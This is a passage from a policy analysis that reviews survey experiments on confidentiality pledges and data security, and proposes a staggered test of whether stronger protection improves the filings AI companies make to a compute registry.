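The result on household income looks like the earlier finding about suspicion. The extra sentence lowered the odds of answering by a factor of 1.7, so if 90 percent would have answered after the original pledge, about 84 percent would have answered after the longer one. But the sentence had no significant effect on any other question, and one such result among about ten questions could easily be chance. In the first online test, the small difference was in the opposite direction. *Exploring Respondents’ Perceptions of Data Confidentiality and Enhanced Cybersecurity* (Swallow, Kaplan and Edgar, 2017) reports that 1.3 percent left household income blank after the old pledge and 0.6 percent after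 the new one.

The second online test also varied when participants answered questions about their privacy concerns. Participants who answered them before reading the pledge were less willing to give either their personal or their household income than those who answered them afterwards. Asking about privacy before the pledge may discourage disclosure more than using a longer pledge does.

People's statements about confidentiality were a poor guide to their behavior. In the first online test, 60 percent said that how BLS protected their data would affect their decision to take part, yet the pledge they had read made no difference. Between 38 and 46 percent, depending on the version, also wrongly thought that BLS could give their data to other statistical agencies for making policy. Companies' comment letters deserve some of the same caution, although a company's lawyers will have read the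 clause.

The online tests had a more basic weakness. Before participants saw the pledge, they read a disclaimer. In the research plan (Edgar 2016, *Note to Reviewer*), the disclaimer said that BLS could not guarantee the protection of their responses because an outside company's servers would hold them. The pledge was a text for participants to judge and did not cover the answers they were giving, so it is unlikely to have changed those answers much.

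The BLS wording was also rather flattering to the government, because it describes the scanning as protection and does not mention that staff at another agency might see some of the data. About half of the 23 former respondents said the wording would make them more willing to take part. The survey of principals is more useful because one version named DHS openly, but with about 1,370 principals for each version, it could easily have missed a true difference of three percentage points.

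Two civil-rights groups objected to the Census Bureau's new pledge. One of them, Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked that Bureau employees do the scanning, or that the DHS staff doing it take the Bureau's oath of confidentiality. The Bureau's reply, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2017), points out that the law gave DHS access regardless of earlier protections, but only for cybersecurity, and that the system did not decrypt people's answers. These groups noticed a change in access that most individual respondents apparently ignored, and AI companies are likely to behave more like the groups.

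### Evidence on businesses

Businesses make up most of the respondents to BLS surveys, and Edgar planned to concentrate on them. Interviewers were to ask how people would react if a survey with the new pledge requested payroll figures, personal information about employees or proprietary marketing plans. The online test was to include only people who worked full-time in an office. But only 57 percent of the sample that Swallow and colleagues describe worked full-time, and the researchers treat that sample as a stand-in for households. The online results therefore provide very little evidence of how a business would respond.

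School principals are a better comparison because they respond on behalf of an organisation and may need to consult someone first. But a public school has few secrets that a rival could sell. For firms with real competitors, the best evidence compares US companies' Census Bureau filings with their published accounts, though it doesn't isolate the effect of a confidentiality promise.

Half of the letters to principals mentioned the penalties for employees who disclosed data, and this did not significantly affect response either. The penalties come from the same statute that the Energy Information Administration cites in its proposed data centre survey. But the statute itself may matter much more to a company than a sentence about it in a letter, because the company can have a lawyer read the exceptions and estimate how likely a prosecution is.

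### When the protection itself changes

Storing registry data on an offline server costs more than rewording a confidentiality promise, which is almost free, but it also limits what a thief can reach. However, better security can change a firm's answers only if the firm knows about it.

*Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* reports a randomised trial that varied participants' actual privacy, rather than just the description of it, by tracking them in different ways. Greater privacy did not raise the response rate or make the answers more complete, and it had mixed effects on how much sensitive information people disclosed. A larger payment did raise the response rate. The researchers also warn that one group may disclose more than another only because different people chose to take part. A register that every large firm must join would largely avoid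 that problem.

The Data Quality Campaign (2025) reports that the US Education Department can no longer give the confidentiality assurances required by the main federal statistics law for the 2026 round of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of pupils across the country. That law requires agencies to secure their systems, train staff and track who opens the data, so the change could affect these safeguards as well as the wording of the promise. According to the Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, the department said it had too few staff to comply.

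If fewer schools and pupils take part, or they leave more questions blank, the lost protection could be one cause and the staff shortage another, since a smaller office has less time to chase missing answers. Comparing sensitive questions, such as those about a pupil's home, with harmless ones would help separate these causes, because poor follow-up should affect both kinds of question.

A breach at a tax or statistics office would also let researchers compare later returns from people or firms whose records were stolen with returns from similar ones whose records were in another system. A before-and-after comparison would be weaker, because agencies often tighten security after an attack, so it would mix the effects of fear and reassurance. Researchers would need to measure how complete the returns were as well as whether they were filed, since most taxpayers and firms will keep filing whatever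 they think of the agency's security.

### How far the results reach

A confidentiality promise could affect AI companies more than it affects the public, or less. A company has much more to lose from a leaked training plan than most people do from a leaked survey answer, and the review by Singer, Von Thurn and Miller found an effect only for sensitive data. A company's lawyers will also notice a weak clause. But they will discount a reassurance with no legal force, and a company that is required to file has no decision to make about taking part.

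The experiments also mainly measure whether people respond at all. A compute registry would more often face a firm that returns the form on time but gives a very broad range for next year's training, which a count of returned forms would miss. For these reasons, the experiments are decent evidence that a registry shouldn't expect much from rewording its pledge, but weak evidence about whether it should buy better security.

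### A test that a registry could run

A registry with 15 firms is too small to copy experiments that send different letters to thousands of households, but it can compare each firm's answers across fields. It could phase in stronger protection for one group of fields at a time, which it might have to do anyway while building its systems.

Suppose firms report their location, capacity, planned training and cyber protections every quarter. Every field starts with encrypted submission, because it would be irresponsible to leave training plans in an ordinary inbox for the sake of an experiment. After two quarters, one group of fields moves to a stronger regime, in which the registry receives answers on an offline machine and deletes them after 12 months. Another group moves each quarter, so all four groups are under the stronger regime by the sixth quarter. The questions, penalties and legal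 rules on disclosure stay the same throughout.

The agency should draw the order at random, separately for each firm. Four groups can be ordered in only 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so if every firm had the same order, luck alone would produce even a perfect-looking result 1 time in 24.

The effect of the protection is then

effect = (P₂ − P₁) − (W₂ − W₁)

where P is the completeness of the newly protected fields, W is the completeness of the fields still waiting, and 1 and 2 mark the quarters before and after the change. If complete answers rise from 60 to 80 percent in the protected fields and from 70 to 75 percent in the others, the effect is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes improvements that have nothing to do with security, such as firms getting used to the form.

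A filled box is not necessarily a truthful one, so the agency also needs something to compare it with:

| Field | What to compare it with | When |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Satellite images and planning records | At once |
| Capacity | Chip sellers' deliveries and utilities' records | Within a few months |
| Planned training | The firm's own records of the finished run | After training |
| Cyber protections | Inspections of a few randomly chosen sites | After each inspection |

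An inspector could check a training plan a year later against the kind of records that the EU's AI Act already makes developers keep. The agency could measure how vague an answer is by dividing the top of its range by the bottom. A plan for 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations scores 10, while a plan for 3 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ scores about 1.7 and is far more useful if the finished run falls within that range. The rate of inspections would have to stay constant, because firms that expect more inspections will answer more carefully regardless of how secure they think the server is.

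The agency could introduce each protection in two steps to separate the effect of the promise from that of the security. It would first describe the new system to the firms, then a quarter later invite their security staff to examine it and watch it delete a test file. If answers improve only after the visit, the firms probably hadn't believed the description. The two steps would lengthen the test, as would introducing offline intake and deletion dates separately to find out which works.

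The firms would know about the test, and a few large companies can share information through a trade association. Some might withhold answers until the stronger protection took effect, which would exaggerate its effect. Others might leave blanks to press for still more protection. To discourage this, the agency could give an auditor the full schedule in advance, reveal each step only as it begins, and commit to finishing the schedule however firms respond.

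The agency should start the test only once it is checking filings and penalising firms that leave gaps. Otherwise firms may leave boxes blank no matter how good the security is, as in the earlier example of the $200 million secret.
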